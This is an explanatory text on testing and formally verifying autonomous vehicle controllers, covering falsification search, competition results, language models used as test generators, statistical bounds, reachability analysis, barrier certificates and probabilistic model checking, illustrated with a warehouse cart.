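Once a formula matches what its author meant, testers need runs to check against it. A good controller may fail too rarely for them to find violations by simulating ordinary journeys, so they can search for violations deliberately, which is called falsification. Falsification usually uses each run's robustness to choose what to try next.

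### The search loop

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain the loop with a simulated car that has an automatic gearbox. (A cyber-physical system is a machine under software control.) The car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds, and the search works like this:

1. Testers turn everything that may vary into a list of numbers. Here these are seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over a 50-second run, with smooth curves joining them. Each test is therefore a list of ten numbers.
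2. The simulator runs the car with those pedal movements.
3. A monitor computes the robustness, which is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.
4. If the robustness is below zero, the search has found a violation and stops. Otherwise, the algorithm chooses ten new numbers.

One test applies full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards. The car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the robustness is about 0.4. Another test applies full throttle throughout. The car reaches 120.2, so the robustness is about −0.2 and the test is a counterexample.

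For the warehouse cart, the list might contain the starting position, the obstacle's position, the grip of the floor and the moment when a worker steps into the aisle. The search can't find failures that depend on something the testers left off the list. If the cart fails only when two workers appear at once, it will pass every test with one worker.

The form of the inputs can matter more than the search algorithm. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the falsification part of a yearly competition for verification software. One requirement says that the car must stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When entrants could choose the shape of the pedal inputs, random testing found a violation in one of ten attempts, after 923 simulations. When each pedal input had to stay constant between jumps at least five seconds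 apart, random testing found a violation in all ten attempts, after about 20 simulations on average.

### Choosing the next test

Random testing draws each test independently, without using the robustness. It is easy to run on many computers at once, and it finds common failures quickly. It does badly when a failure requires several inputs to be extreme together. For example, breaking the speed rule requires the throttle to stay near its maximum for most of 20 seconds.

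Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the robustness of any untried test and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The algorithm then picks a test that is likely to fail or one in a region where it has little data. Suppose the cart's robustness is 0.6 with the obstacle 1 m from its route and 0.2 with the obstacle at 0.6 m. The next test might put the obstacle at 0.4 m, because the trend suggests a failure there, or on the other side of the route, where there are no results yet. The method works best when similar tests have similar robustness.

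A surrogate is a fast approximation of a slow simulator. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulate a batch of runs and train either a neural network or a decision tree on them. They then search the surrogate for inputs that it predicts will fail, and re-run each predicted failure on the original system. If a neural network's prediction was a false alarm, their software excludes that case and searches again. A decision tree takes less computation to build, and its branches describe whole regions of risky inputs, such as "throttle above 80 in the first ten seconds", so the software can draw several tests from each region. Each false alarm uses one extra simulation. Failures that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be passes are more of a problem, because the search is unlikely to simulate them.

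All of these methods accept any failure, however unlikely. For example, a search might report that the cart hits a worker who sprints into its side just as two sensors fail. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. At each time step, the search algorithm picks a disturbance and receives a reward equal to the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty, which is reduced if the run came close to failing.

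Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best-scoring failure is the one whose disturbances are most likely to occur together. A crash that needs three independent sensor errors, each with a 1 in 100 chance, scores −13.8. A crash that needs a single error with a 1 in 1,000 chance scores −6.9, so the search ranks it higher, and an engineer would probably want to fix it first. The ranking depends on how accurate the estimated probabilities are. The most likely failure may also account for only a small part of the total risk if there are thousands of slightly less likely ones.

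### What the 2026 competition found

The 2026 competition used seven simulated systems and a set of artificial ones. The most relevant here are the car with the gearbox and a line of five cars in which four follow the first. The others include a pacemaker, a steam condenser and an F-16's ground-avoidance system. None of them is a vehicle navigating to a destination, so the results are better evidence about search algorithms than about goal-reaching vehicles. Entrants made ten attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt.

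The table shows results for five requirements, using the fixed input format. Each entry gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, followed in brackets by the mean number of simulations in those successful attempts. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to pick the inputs step by step. ForeSee searches different parts of the formula separately, so that engine speeds in the thousands don't outweigh road speeds in the tens. GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to generate the next tests, and ConBO-LS is a form of Bayesian optimisation.

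| Requirement | Random testing | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays under 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| After a shift into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 10 (48) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) | 10 (37) |
| If the engine stays under 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed stays under 50 for the first 8 | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
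| The gap between the fourth and fifth cars never exceeds 40 | 10 (16) | 10 (5) | 10 (39) | 10 (2) | 10 (18) |
| A nested timing rule on two gaps in the line of cars | 10 (37) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |

CRLFal has the best record on the two car models, the only models for which its developers submitted results. It found violations of 15 of their 16 requirements in all ten attempts and of the other in eight, with a limit of 100 simulations per attempt instead of 1,500. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner, because every tool had strengths and weaknesses and many entries were partial.

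The comparison is uneven in other ways. ConBO-LS had to split 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model, which partly explains why it did worse than random testing on the engine-speed rule. Another tool, ATheNA, used hints about where to search, which its developers wrote after reverse-engineering each model. Testers who know their vehicle well could do the same, but the results would then depend on the tester as well as the algorithm.

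The organisers checked many of the reported failures with separate software. They could not confirm some of the failures reported by FalCAuN, a tool that samples signals only at intervals and can miss what happens in between. The checking software also rejected some valid tests of a fuel controller because the exported file had rounded the throttle angle up to 61.2 degrees, just outside the permitted range.

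### Language models as falsifiers

GLLMPro's results varied widely between rules. It found a violation of the speed rule with its first test in all ten attempts, while random testing never found one. But on the fourth-gear rule, it needed about three times as many simulations as random testing.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found a similar pattern with their tool, LLM-Falsifier. Its prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent tests with their robustness scores. It also includes samples of the vehicle's output and the moment that determined each score, such as "speed was 119.6 at 20 seconds". The language model returns one new test, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

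In the main experiment, LLM-Falsifier used GPT-5 mini to make ten attempts at each of 21 requirements from the 2025 competition. To save money, the researchers stopped each attempt after 100 simulations, while the competing tools had been allowed 1,500. They ranked the tools by number of successful attempts, then by mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six of them, it found a violation with the first simulation in every attempt. A purely numerical search could do that only by luck, because it has no information to guide its first simulation.

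Much of this advantage comes from the names. With a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, the researchers first tried a prompt that only numbered the inputs and left out the formula. The model took 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed rule and failed in one attempt. When the prompt included the formula and words such as "throttle" and "speed", the average fell to 1.4 and every attempt succeeded. The model already knew that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster. (The benchmarks have also been public for years, so the models may have come across them in training.)

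LLM-Falsifier does much worse when everyday knowledge doesn't help. For a requirement on a neural network that positions a magnet, it found a violation in one attempt out of ten, while random testing found one in all ten, after 39 simulations on average. It also found no violations of two gear-change rules. Gears are whole numbers, so the robustness stays the same across many different tests and doesn't show which direction to search. Each test of the gearbox car took 82 seconds on average with GPT-5 mini, which is reasonable when a simulation takes an hour but not when it takes a second. Larger models with more reasoning usually needed fewer simulations, so models newer than these 2025 ones would probably do better.

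### Tests that are hard but possible to pass

A search that can put obstacles anywhere can easily make the cart fail by blocking the only aisle. Every controller would fail this test, so it can't distinguish a good controller from a bad one. It might show whether the cart stops safely when it can't get through, but that is a different requirement from reaching the goal.

Scenario languages help testers to control which situations they generate. Scenic, one of the best known, is a programming language in which a program describes a whole family of scenes. For the cart, part of a program might look like this:

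```
ego = new Cart at (0, 0)
worker = new Worker ahead of ego by Range(1, 3)
require (distance from worker to loadingPoint) > 0.8
```

The second line places a worker at a random distance between 1 and 3 m ahead. The third line discards scenes in which the worker stands too close to the loading point. With the cart's usual limits of 0.3 m for arrival and 0.5 m for clearance, a distance of more than 0.8 m keeps the whole goal area usable. Scenic then generates as many scenes as the testers want. A search algorithm can also choose the random values, to look for failures within the family. Scenic enforces only the conditions that the testers write, so this program could still generate a scene in which the worker blocks the aisle.

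Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023), in *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications*, generate difficult tests without knowing anything about the controller. Their requirement has the same shape as the cart's formula. To measure how hard an obstacle layout is, they ask how fast the vehicle could progress towards the goal if it took the best safe action available. The hardest layout is the one that makes this best rate as low as possible:

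hardest layout = the d that minimises [ the largest progress rate over all safe actions u ]

Suppose the cart can move at up to 1 m/s. With the obstacle beside its route, the cart can safely approach the goal at 1 m/s. With the obstacle partly in the way, the cart has to steer around it and can safely approach the goal at only 0.6 m/s. The algorithm picks the second layout and repeats the calculation as the cart moves, so the obstacle moves too.

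Akella and colleagues assume that the requirement is satisfiable, because they consider tests of an impossible requirement irrelevant. This assumption requires only that the vehicle can succeed in at least one layout, which may not be the one the algorithm picks. They prove that their tests are "realizable", meaning that the calculation always produces a test, not that the vehicle can pass it. If some layout leaves the vehicle with no safe action, the basic method treats that layout as the hardest test and selects it. The tests are also the hardest only from moment to moment, so a different sequence of moves might be harder overall. An extended version restricts which layouts are allowed at each moment, and the researchers used it to test a four-legged robot among moving obstacles. Testers who want a hard but passable test still have to check separately that a safe route exists.

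Zeng and colleagues, whose language model drafts formulas for dangerous driving scenarios, include such a check. Their software first edits the path of another car so that it threatens a test vehicle that doesn't react. It then fixes that path and looks for a response that begins 0.6 seconds after the threat becomes visible and avoids a collision. If it finds one, the threat was avoidable, so the test is fair and a crash counts as the planner's failure.

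The researchers tested the method on 400 recorded or generated traffic scenes in which a car either cut in or braked ahead. The software produced a valid scenario in 71% of attempts, compared with 57% for a hand-written score whose weights the researchers had tuned for each type of scenario. When they let the software adjust the other car to satisfy the test vehicle's safety requirements, it moved that car out of the way, and the success rate fell to 1%. They also gave the test vehicle a simple braking response that used no information about what the other car would do next. The vehicle avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios and never needed to brake harder than 2 m/s². The method succeeded much less often for turns across traffic, with a rate of 13% on one dataset and at most 2% on the other.

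Two learned driving planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on the generated scenarios than on the original scenes. The failure rate depends heavily on how dangerous the tester makes the scenarios. On the same 64 braking cases, one planner failed in 13% of the standard scenarios and in 42% of the versions that demanded harder braking. Neither rate is an estimate of how often that planner would crash on a road.

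Testers can also restrict a search to realistic scenes. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Apollo, Baidu's complete driving system, by moving ordinary roadside objects such as bins, benches and trees. Their search used the robustness of traffic laws written in STL, but could place objects only where real guidelines allow them. It made Apollo break 15 of 24 testable laws in simulation. In most cases the car hesitated or failed to proceed, which is a failure to reach the goal rather than a collision. But in one case, a harmless-looking arrangement of bins led Apollo to read a red light as green.

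### What 1,000 clean runs show

Suppose the cart completes 1,000 simulated runs without a failure. If each run has the same chance p of failing and the runs are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. At any higher failure rate, at least 95% of such test series would include a failure, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%.

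After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. For twenty clean runs, the exact limit is about 14%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs, or almost six years of simulated driving if each run covers one minute. Testers can use many computers at once, but they still need the same number of runs. A single failure in 1,000 runs would raise the limit from about 0.3% to about 0.47%.

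The calculation assumes that testers draw the conditions at random from the situations the cart will meet in use and don't adjust the cart to the test. If they find a failure and fix it, they need to test the cart on a new random set of conditions. A clean result on the same 1,000 runs would show much less, because they chose the fix to pass those runs.

The speed rule from the competition shows how much the choice of conditions matters. Ten attempts at random testing, each with 1,500 simulations, found no violations. By the same arithmetic, the failure rate is below 0.02% for cars whose pedals move at random. But a driver who holds the throttle down breaks the rule every time, and real drivers are far more likely to do that than a random number generator is.

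### Why a failed search gives no such bound

In practice, a search that finds no failures in 1,000 simulations is often stronger evidence of safety than 1,000 random runs without a failure, because the search is designed to cause failures. But the 3/n calculation does not apply to the search, because the algorithm chooses each test based on earlier ones. It might run 900 of the 1,000 simulations on small variations of one near miss and never test the part of the warehouse where the cart fails.

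The pressure in the competition's steam condenser must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) records that the tool FReaK broke this requirement in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK fits a simple linear surrogate to the simulator and calculates which reachable trajectory has the lowest robustness. Every other tool that tried the condenser that year failed to break the requirement. FReaK did not enter in 2026, and no tool broke the requirement that year. Someone who saw only the 2026 results might have wrongly concluded that the condenser was safe.

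Some algorithms try to provide a statistical bound as well as search for violations. Part-X divides the possible tests into regions, models the robustness in each, and estimates what share of all tests would fail. In the 2026 results from Khandait and colleagues, several of these estimates are clearly too low. For the F-16, Part-X found no violation and put the upper limit on that share at zero with 95% confidence, but ConBO-LS, from the same toolbox, found a violation in all ten attempts.

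On a second-gear rule, Part-X itself found a violation in every attempt, yet its upper limit was again zero to the precision given. Random testing needed 74 simulations on average to break that rule, which suggests that about 1% of tests fail. The error may arise because robustness jumps when the gear changes, while Part-X relies on it being continuous within small regions. The organisers chose not to analyse these estimates in depth, but they ask future entrants to supply more of them.

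### Aiming at rare failures and correcting for it

Importance sampling lets testers simulate rare, dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use and still estimate the true failure rate. To correct for the oversampling, testers weight each result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of condition x in use and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose a worker steps out in front of the cart in 1 of every 10,000 journeys. The testers run 1,000 simulations and include the worker in half of them. The cart hits the worker in 100 of those 500 runs. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is:

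(100 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.00002

That is one crash in 50,000 journeys, with a standard error of about 10%. To estimate the rate this accurately with ordinary random runs, the testers would need more than five million. Falsification and adaptive stress testing can help by finding dangerous conditions that are worth sampling more often.

The saving applies only to the kind of failure the testers targeted. In the other 500 runs, nobody stepped out and nothing went wrong. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the cart fails in less than about 0.6% of such journeys, a limit 300 times the estimated rate of hitting the worker. An unexpected fault, such as a wheel slipping on a wet patch, could be much more common than the failure the testers measured. The testers also need an accurate value for p(x). If workers actually step out in 1 of every 1,000 journeys, the true crash rate is ten times the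 estimate.

### When the simulator is wrong

All these results are about the simulated cart. Suppose the cart starts braking at 2 m/s when it is 2.6 m from an obstacle. In the simulator, it slows by 1 m/s every second, so it stops after 2 m. That leaves it 0.6 m from the obstacle, which satisfies the 0.5 m rule. On a dusty floor, the real cart slows by only 0.8 m/s every second, so it needs 2.5 m to stop. It ends up 0.1 m from the obstacle, which violates the rule.

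Engineers are more likely to catch a simulator error that causes a false failure than one that causes a false pass. They can repeat a reported failure with a real vehicle on a test track, and if it doesn't happen there, they have lost some time. They have no similar reason to repeat a particular pass. The real failure rate can be as high as the failure rate in simulation plus the chance that the vehicle passes in simulation but fails in reality. If that chance is 1%, even three million clean simulations can't bring this upper limit below 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is under 1%, testers need about 300 randomly chosen real runs in conditions that they also simulate, with no case where the vehicle passes in simulation but fails in reality.

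Cameras and other sensors are especially hard to simulate. The bins that made Apollo misread a traffic light were computer-generated, so Apollo might not make the same mistake with a real camera, and it might make others that don't appear in simulation.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated tests with track tests. They used Scenic to describe situations in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a car, ran Apollo through them in a simulator, and repeated selected tests on a track with a real car and a dummy pedestrian. Roughly 60% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and over 90% of the safe ones were also safe there. The simulator was useful for choosing which tests to run with the real car. But the track tests were few and hand-picked, so they can't show how often a simulated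 pass would be wrong in everyday driving. Even a small share of wrong passes would be far too many to support a claim of one failure in a million.

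## When can a vehicle's controller be proved safe?

A search tries one simulated run at a time, so the cart could still fail from an untested starting point between two tested ones. To prove that the cart never fails, software can follow whole sets of states instead of single ones, or look for a boundary that no run can cross. Where some risk is unavoidable, the software can compute the chance of a safe arrival.

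### Following a whole set of states

The reachable set at a given time contains every state the vehicle could be in, given all the allowed starts and disturbances. Suppose the cart drives straight towards a line on the floor that it must not cross. Let d be its distance to the line in metres. Once a second, the controller sets the speed v, in metres per second, to half of d, so the cart slows down as it gets closer:

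v = 0.5 · d, and after one second the new distance is d − v

The cart may start anywhere between 4 and 6 m from the line. It must never cross the line, and it must be within 1 m of it after three seconds. This controller is safe because the cart's distance d from the line halves every second and never goes below zero. After three seconds, the cart is between 0.5 and 0.75 m away.

Real controllers are rarely this easy to simplify, so software works in stages. It pushes the set of distances through the controller, pushes the result through the equations of motion, encloses the outcome in a simple shape and repeats. With plain ranges of numbers, the first two seconds go like this:

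1. The distance is 4 to 6, so the speed is 2 to 3.
2. The smallest new distance is 4 − 3 = 1 and the largest is 6 − 2 = 4.
3. The distance is now 1 to 4, so the speed is 0.5 to 2.
4. The smallest new distance is 1 − 2 = −1 and the largest is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances the cart can really have (m) | 4 to 6 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Computed enclosure (m) | 4 to 6 | 1 to 4 | −1 to 3.5 | −2.75 to 4 |

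The enclosure crosses the line after two seconds, so the proof fails even though the cart is safe. The error comes from step 2, which combines a distance of 4 m with a speed of 3 m/s, although only a cart 6 m away would drive that fast. Each new enclosure is calculated from the previous one, including its impossible states, so the error builds up. Each second, the true range halves in width while the enclosure becomes 50% wider.

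One remedy is to split the starting range into pieces and follow each one separately. Proving that the cart stays behind the line for two seconds takes 2 pieces. Proving it for three seconds takes 7, for four seconds 20, and for five seconds 61, so each extra second roughly triples the number of pieces. A vehicle with several uncertain quantities needs pieces for every combination of them.

A better remedy here is to track how the speed depends on the distance. The starting distance is 5 + β, where β is an unknown between −1 and 1. The speed is then 2.5 + 0.5β, and subtracting it leaves 2.5 + 0.5β, which is exactly 2 to 3 m. After three seconds the distance is 0.625 + 0.125β, or 0.5 to 0.75 m, and the proof succeeds. A set written this way, as a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1, is called a zonotope. Zonotopes are exact when every relationship is a straight line. Curved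 relationships, such as the effect of a car's heading on its position, still require some slack, and some tools reduce that slack by using polynomials in the unknowns.

The same idea works backwards in time. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) defines a backward reachable set as the states that can lead to a chosen target set. If the target is a collision and the definition requires every possible action to lead there, the set contains the states from which a collision is unavoidable. If the target is the goal and the definition requires only one suitable sequence of actions to lead there, the set contains the states from which the vehicle can still arrive.

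### When the controller is a neural network

A neural network alternates between two operations. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up, and a zonotope can represent the resulting set of values exactly. Each neuron then applies a bent or curved function, most commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose the input x to a ReLU neuron can be anything from −1 to 1. The graph of the output has a kink at zero, so software can enclose it in a straight band between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. The band contains every true output, but also impossible ones, such as −0.5. For a controller with a hundred neurons, the software may add impossible outputs at many of them each time the controller chooses an action.

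*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the neural-network controller part of the yearly verification competition. It included four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and twelve benchmarks, though not every tool was tried on every benchmark. The table shows the tasks most like those of a vehicle that must stay safe or reach a goal. The numbers are seconds of computing time for a successful proof, and a dash means the report gives no result.

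| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with cruise control: keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Simple car model: drive about 10 m and be almost stopped in a small goal area within 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Robot with ordinary training: avoid an obstacle and be at the goal after 6 s | 412 | 135 | – | not proved |
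| Same robot task, with training on sets of states | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor: climb to a set height and stay there | 33 | 3,466 | – | not proved |
| Spacecraft: stay under a speed limit for 40 s while docking | not proved | – | – | not proved |

The robot task is a reach-avoid requirement like the cart's, so software can already prove that a small learned controller meets both halves. The two robot controllers have the same number of neurons, but the first was trained on individual states and the second on small sets of states, with each update based on the whole set. CORA proved the second controller about 180 times faster than the first, and CROWN-Reach had to split the starting area into only 25 pieces for the second, compared with 640 for the first. Two correct controllers can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to prove correct, but one controller of each kind is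 too few to show how much training on sets usually helps.

Proofs mostly fail because the tools overestimate the set of states a vehicle can reach. Simulations suggested that the quadrotor's controller was correct, but JuliaReach could prove it only from starting ranges 100 times narrower. On the docking task, CORA's simulated runs looked stable while its computed set grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved speed limit, which depends on the distance from the other spacecraft. The spacecraft can also start very close to that limit. In the fastest, closest corner of the starting set, it moves at 0.396 m/s, and the limit there is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach proved the controller safe on this task after halving the range of starting velocities.

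Safety is also harder to prove when the controller makes decisions often. In one benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so a tool has to bound the network's possible outputs 500 times. Only CORA completed the proof, and only after each starting range was shrunk to 40% of its original size.

A tool can also prove that a controller breaks its requirement. CORA first simulates random runs. If a run breaks the requirement, CORA recomputes it with sets, so that rounding errors in the simulator can't produce a false violation. In this competition, three tools each showed within seven seconds that an aeroplane controller broke its requirement.

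These problems are small. The robot starts at rest somewhere in a 20 cm square, facing one exact direction. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, so none works from camera images. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the lists of proved and unproved tasks were essentially unchanged. The main improvement was in speed. For example, JuliaReach took 7 seconds instead of 16 for the simple car.

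### A boundary that no run can cross

The three-second proof for the cart says nothing about the fourth second. A barrier certificate avoids this limitation because it doesn't follow the vehicle through time. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, introduced the method. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

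- B is greater than 0 in every unsafe state.
- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- Wherever B is exactly 0, the vehicle's motion makes B decrease.

For a run to reach an unsafe state, B would have to rise from zero or below to above zero. B changes continuously, so it would have to pass through zero on the way up. The third condition rules this out, however long the run lasts.

For example, suppose the cart drives along an aisle and y is its sideways distance from the centre line, in metres. It hits a shelf if y reaches 1 or −1, and it starts within 0.3 m of the centre. The controller steers back towards the centre, while the uneven floor pushes the cart sideways at a speed w of up to 0.5 m/s in either direction, so y changes at the rate −y + w. A suitable barrier is:

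B = y² − 0.64

At the shelves, B is 0.36, so the first condition holds. Within 0.3 m of the centre, B is at most −0.55, so the second condition holds. B changes at a rate of 2y(−y + w) and is zero when the cart is 0.8 m from the centre. At that distance, even with the floor's strongest outward push, the rate is 2 × 0.8 × (−0.8 + 0.5) = −0.48. The third condition therefore holds too, so the cart never hits a shelf, however long it drives.

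Now suppose the floor can push at 0.9 m/s. At 0.8 m from the centre, the rate becomes +0.16, so this barrier fails. But B = y² − 0.9025, which is zero at 0.95 m, still works, because its rate there is −0.095. As *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) points out, failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe. (If the disturbance is random and has no firm limit, the method can bound the probability of a failure instead. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, cover both cases.)

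The hard part is finding B. Many methods search among polynomials of a chosen degree. More recent ones train a neural network to act as the barrier, usually by training it on sample states, checking the three conditions everywhere, and training again if the check fails. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and checking. It uses enclosures like those in the previous section to compute a training score that measures how far the conditions are from holding over whole sets of states, so a score of zero proves that they hold.

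The third condition takes the most work because software first has to find where B is zero. Kranzlmüller and colleagues split the state space repeatedly and discard every piece in which B can't be zero. In the aisle example with the 0.5 m/s floor, the steps for positive y could be:

1. For y from 0 to 0.5, B is between −0.64 and −0.39. It is never zero, so discard this piece.
2. For y from 0.5 to 1, B is between −0.39 and 0.36. It may be zero, so split this piece.
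3. For y from 0.5 to 0.75, B is at most −0.0775, so discard this piece too.
4. For y from 0.75 to 1, B may be zero, so enclose its rate of change, −2y² + 2yw. The first term is at most −1.125 and the second is at most 1, so the rate is at most −0.125.

The rate is negative throughout the remaining piece, and by symmetry the same is true on the other side of the aisle. The software did not need to locate the exact boundary at 0.8 m.

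A barrier proves only that a vehicle stays safe, so even a parked cart that never reaches its goal can have one. Proving that the vehicle arrives also requires a quantity that keeps decreasing until it reaches the goal. Some researchers train neural networks to provide both the barrier and this quantity. Engineers also use barriers to correct unsafe actions while a vehicle is driving.

### Computing the chance of arriving

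Sometimes no controller can guarantee a safe arrival, for example when every route carries a small risk of collision. Probabilistic model checking then computes the best achievable chance. It needs a finite MDP, meaning one with a limited number of states and actions. The value V(s) is the highest chance of arriving safely from state s. It is 1 at the goal and 0 in an unsafe state. Everywhere else:

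V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Suppose the cart is at a junction. If it takes the short aisle, it arrives with probability 0.90, collides with probability 0.02, and has to back out to the junction with probability 0.08. If it always tries the short aisle again, its probability V of eventually arriving satisfies V = 0.90 + 0.08 · V, so V is about 0.978. Software usually finds V by starting with V = 0 and applying the formula repeatedly, which gives 0.90, then 0.972, then 0.9778. If a long aisle offers a 0.99 chance of arriving, the software picks that one, so the calculation produces a controller as well as a probability.

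Values that start at zero approach the answer from below, and it can be hard to tell how far they are from it. Some tools therefore run a second calculation that starts at 1 and approaches it from above, and stop when the two results are close enough.

The same models can also give the expected time or energy. *Machine Learning Meets Quantitative Planning* (Jamshidi, Cámara and colleagues, 2019) uses the model checker PRISM to plan missions for a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. In the main example, the robot has to travel between two locations on a map as quickly as possible on a limited battery. The model's state includes the robot's location, heading, speed setting and remaining charge. Driving down one stretch of corridor uses 357 milliwatt-hours (mWh) at half speed and 628 mWh at full speed. The robot stops when it reaches the goal or when the battery falls to its minimum.

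Jamshidi and colleagues ask PRISM for the minimum expected time to reach the goal. PRISM treats the expected time as infinite if the robot might never get there, so it won't choose a fast plan that drains the battery halfway. Suppose the route has two such stretches and the battery holds 1,200 mWh above its minimum. Driving both at full speed needs 1,256 mWh, which is too much. Driving one at full speed and one at half speed needs 985 mWh, so that is the fastest plan that works. (In the published example, each move has only one possible outcome. PRISM also allows several outcomes with probabilities, such as a chance of hitting something in a corridor.)

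Planning time grows quickly with the number of configurations and the number of changes allowed between them. The robot has many configurations because it can switch sensors on and off or use less accurate software to save energy. With 1,000 configurations and one change allowed, planning took about 10 seconds. With two changes it took more than 100 seconds, and with three or more the planner could run out of its 8 GB of memory. The researchers therefore used a learned energy model to discard every configuration that was worse than another in both speed and energy use. With 180 configurations or fewer, planning took less than 10 seconds even with three changes.

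MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested the robot independently by blocking its path or draining its battery during simulated missions. In about 9% of the tests with obstacles, the robot completed fewer tasks than a version that went to the nearest charger when its battery ran low. In about another 18%, it completed more tasks than that version, but not every task. The best plan in the model is not always the best in a more detailed simulator. Most of the battery tests were invalid, often because they were too easy or impossible for any robot, so they provide less evidence.

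### Dividing a continuous world into cells

The TurtleBot's map has a finite number of locations, but most vehicles' positions vary continuously. To build a finite MDP, software divides the range of positions, speeds and angles into cells. The chance of moving to the next cell may differ between points in the same cell, so some tools record the lowest and highest chance for each move. They then compute an arrival probability that holds even in the worst case.

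*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh et al., 2025) compares tools that work this way. In one benchmark, a patrol robot must reach a target square without entering another square, while random noise disturbs its motion. With 1,681 cells, the tool IntervalMDP.jl took about 20 seconds to produce a controller with a guaranteed success probability of 99.98%, averaged over the starting cells. For nominally the same task, the highest probability from AMYTISS, a tool for tasks with a time limit, was 81%. The time limit may explain the difference, but the report doesn't discuss it. With a coarser grid for positions and commands, AMYTISS's figure fell to 65% for the same robot.

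Larger vehicle models are much harder to verify. For a car model with three quantities (two for position and one for direction), the tool IMPaCT needed about 50 minutes and more than 7 GB of memory. For a more realistic model with seven quantities, IntervalMDP.jl used 157,500 cells and computed for about 31 hours, but it could guarantee only that the probability of success was at least zero, which is correct but useless. No cell fitted completely inside the target area, so the software could never confirm that the car had arrived. Smaller cells could fit, but halving the cell width in all seven dimensions would multiply the number of cells by 128.

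When a model is too big for a grid, testers have to go back to estimating probabilities by simulation, which doesn't prove safety. Abate and colleagues describe two automated cars that change into the same lane, with five continuous quantities for each car. In the safest settings, ordinary random simulation produced no collisions, so it estimated the probability of one as zero. For one of these settings, a method that concentrates on runs that come close to a collision gave a better estimate of about 5 in 10 million.

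### What the proof takes for granted

Changing the model can reverse the result of a proof. In the competition for neural-network controllers, immrax modeled the network as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. On a benchmark where the controller must move a pendulum into a safe range, the other three tools proved that the controller works when it acts every 0.05 seconds, while immrax showed that the same network fails when it acts continuously. Both results are correct, but immrax's does not apply to a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds.

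A model may also leave out a component that matters. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous car with three sensible features: a planner that chose its path, a safety system that braked when the car strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that turned the wheels more slowly at low speed. During a tight turn next to a concrete barrier, the car couldn't steer fast enough to follow its path. The safety system braked, which limited the steering even more, and the car could get stuck in the middle of a junction. A proof about the planner alone would not have revealed this problem.

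Zhao and colleagues rate formal methods above simulation and road testing for covering every scenario, but below both for realism. They add that someone has to keep checking the model while the vehicle is in use.

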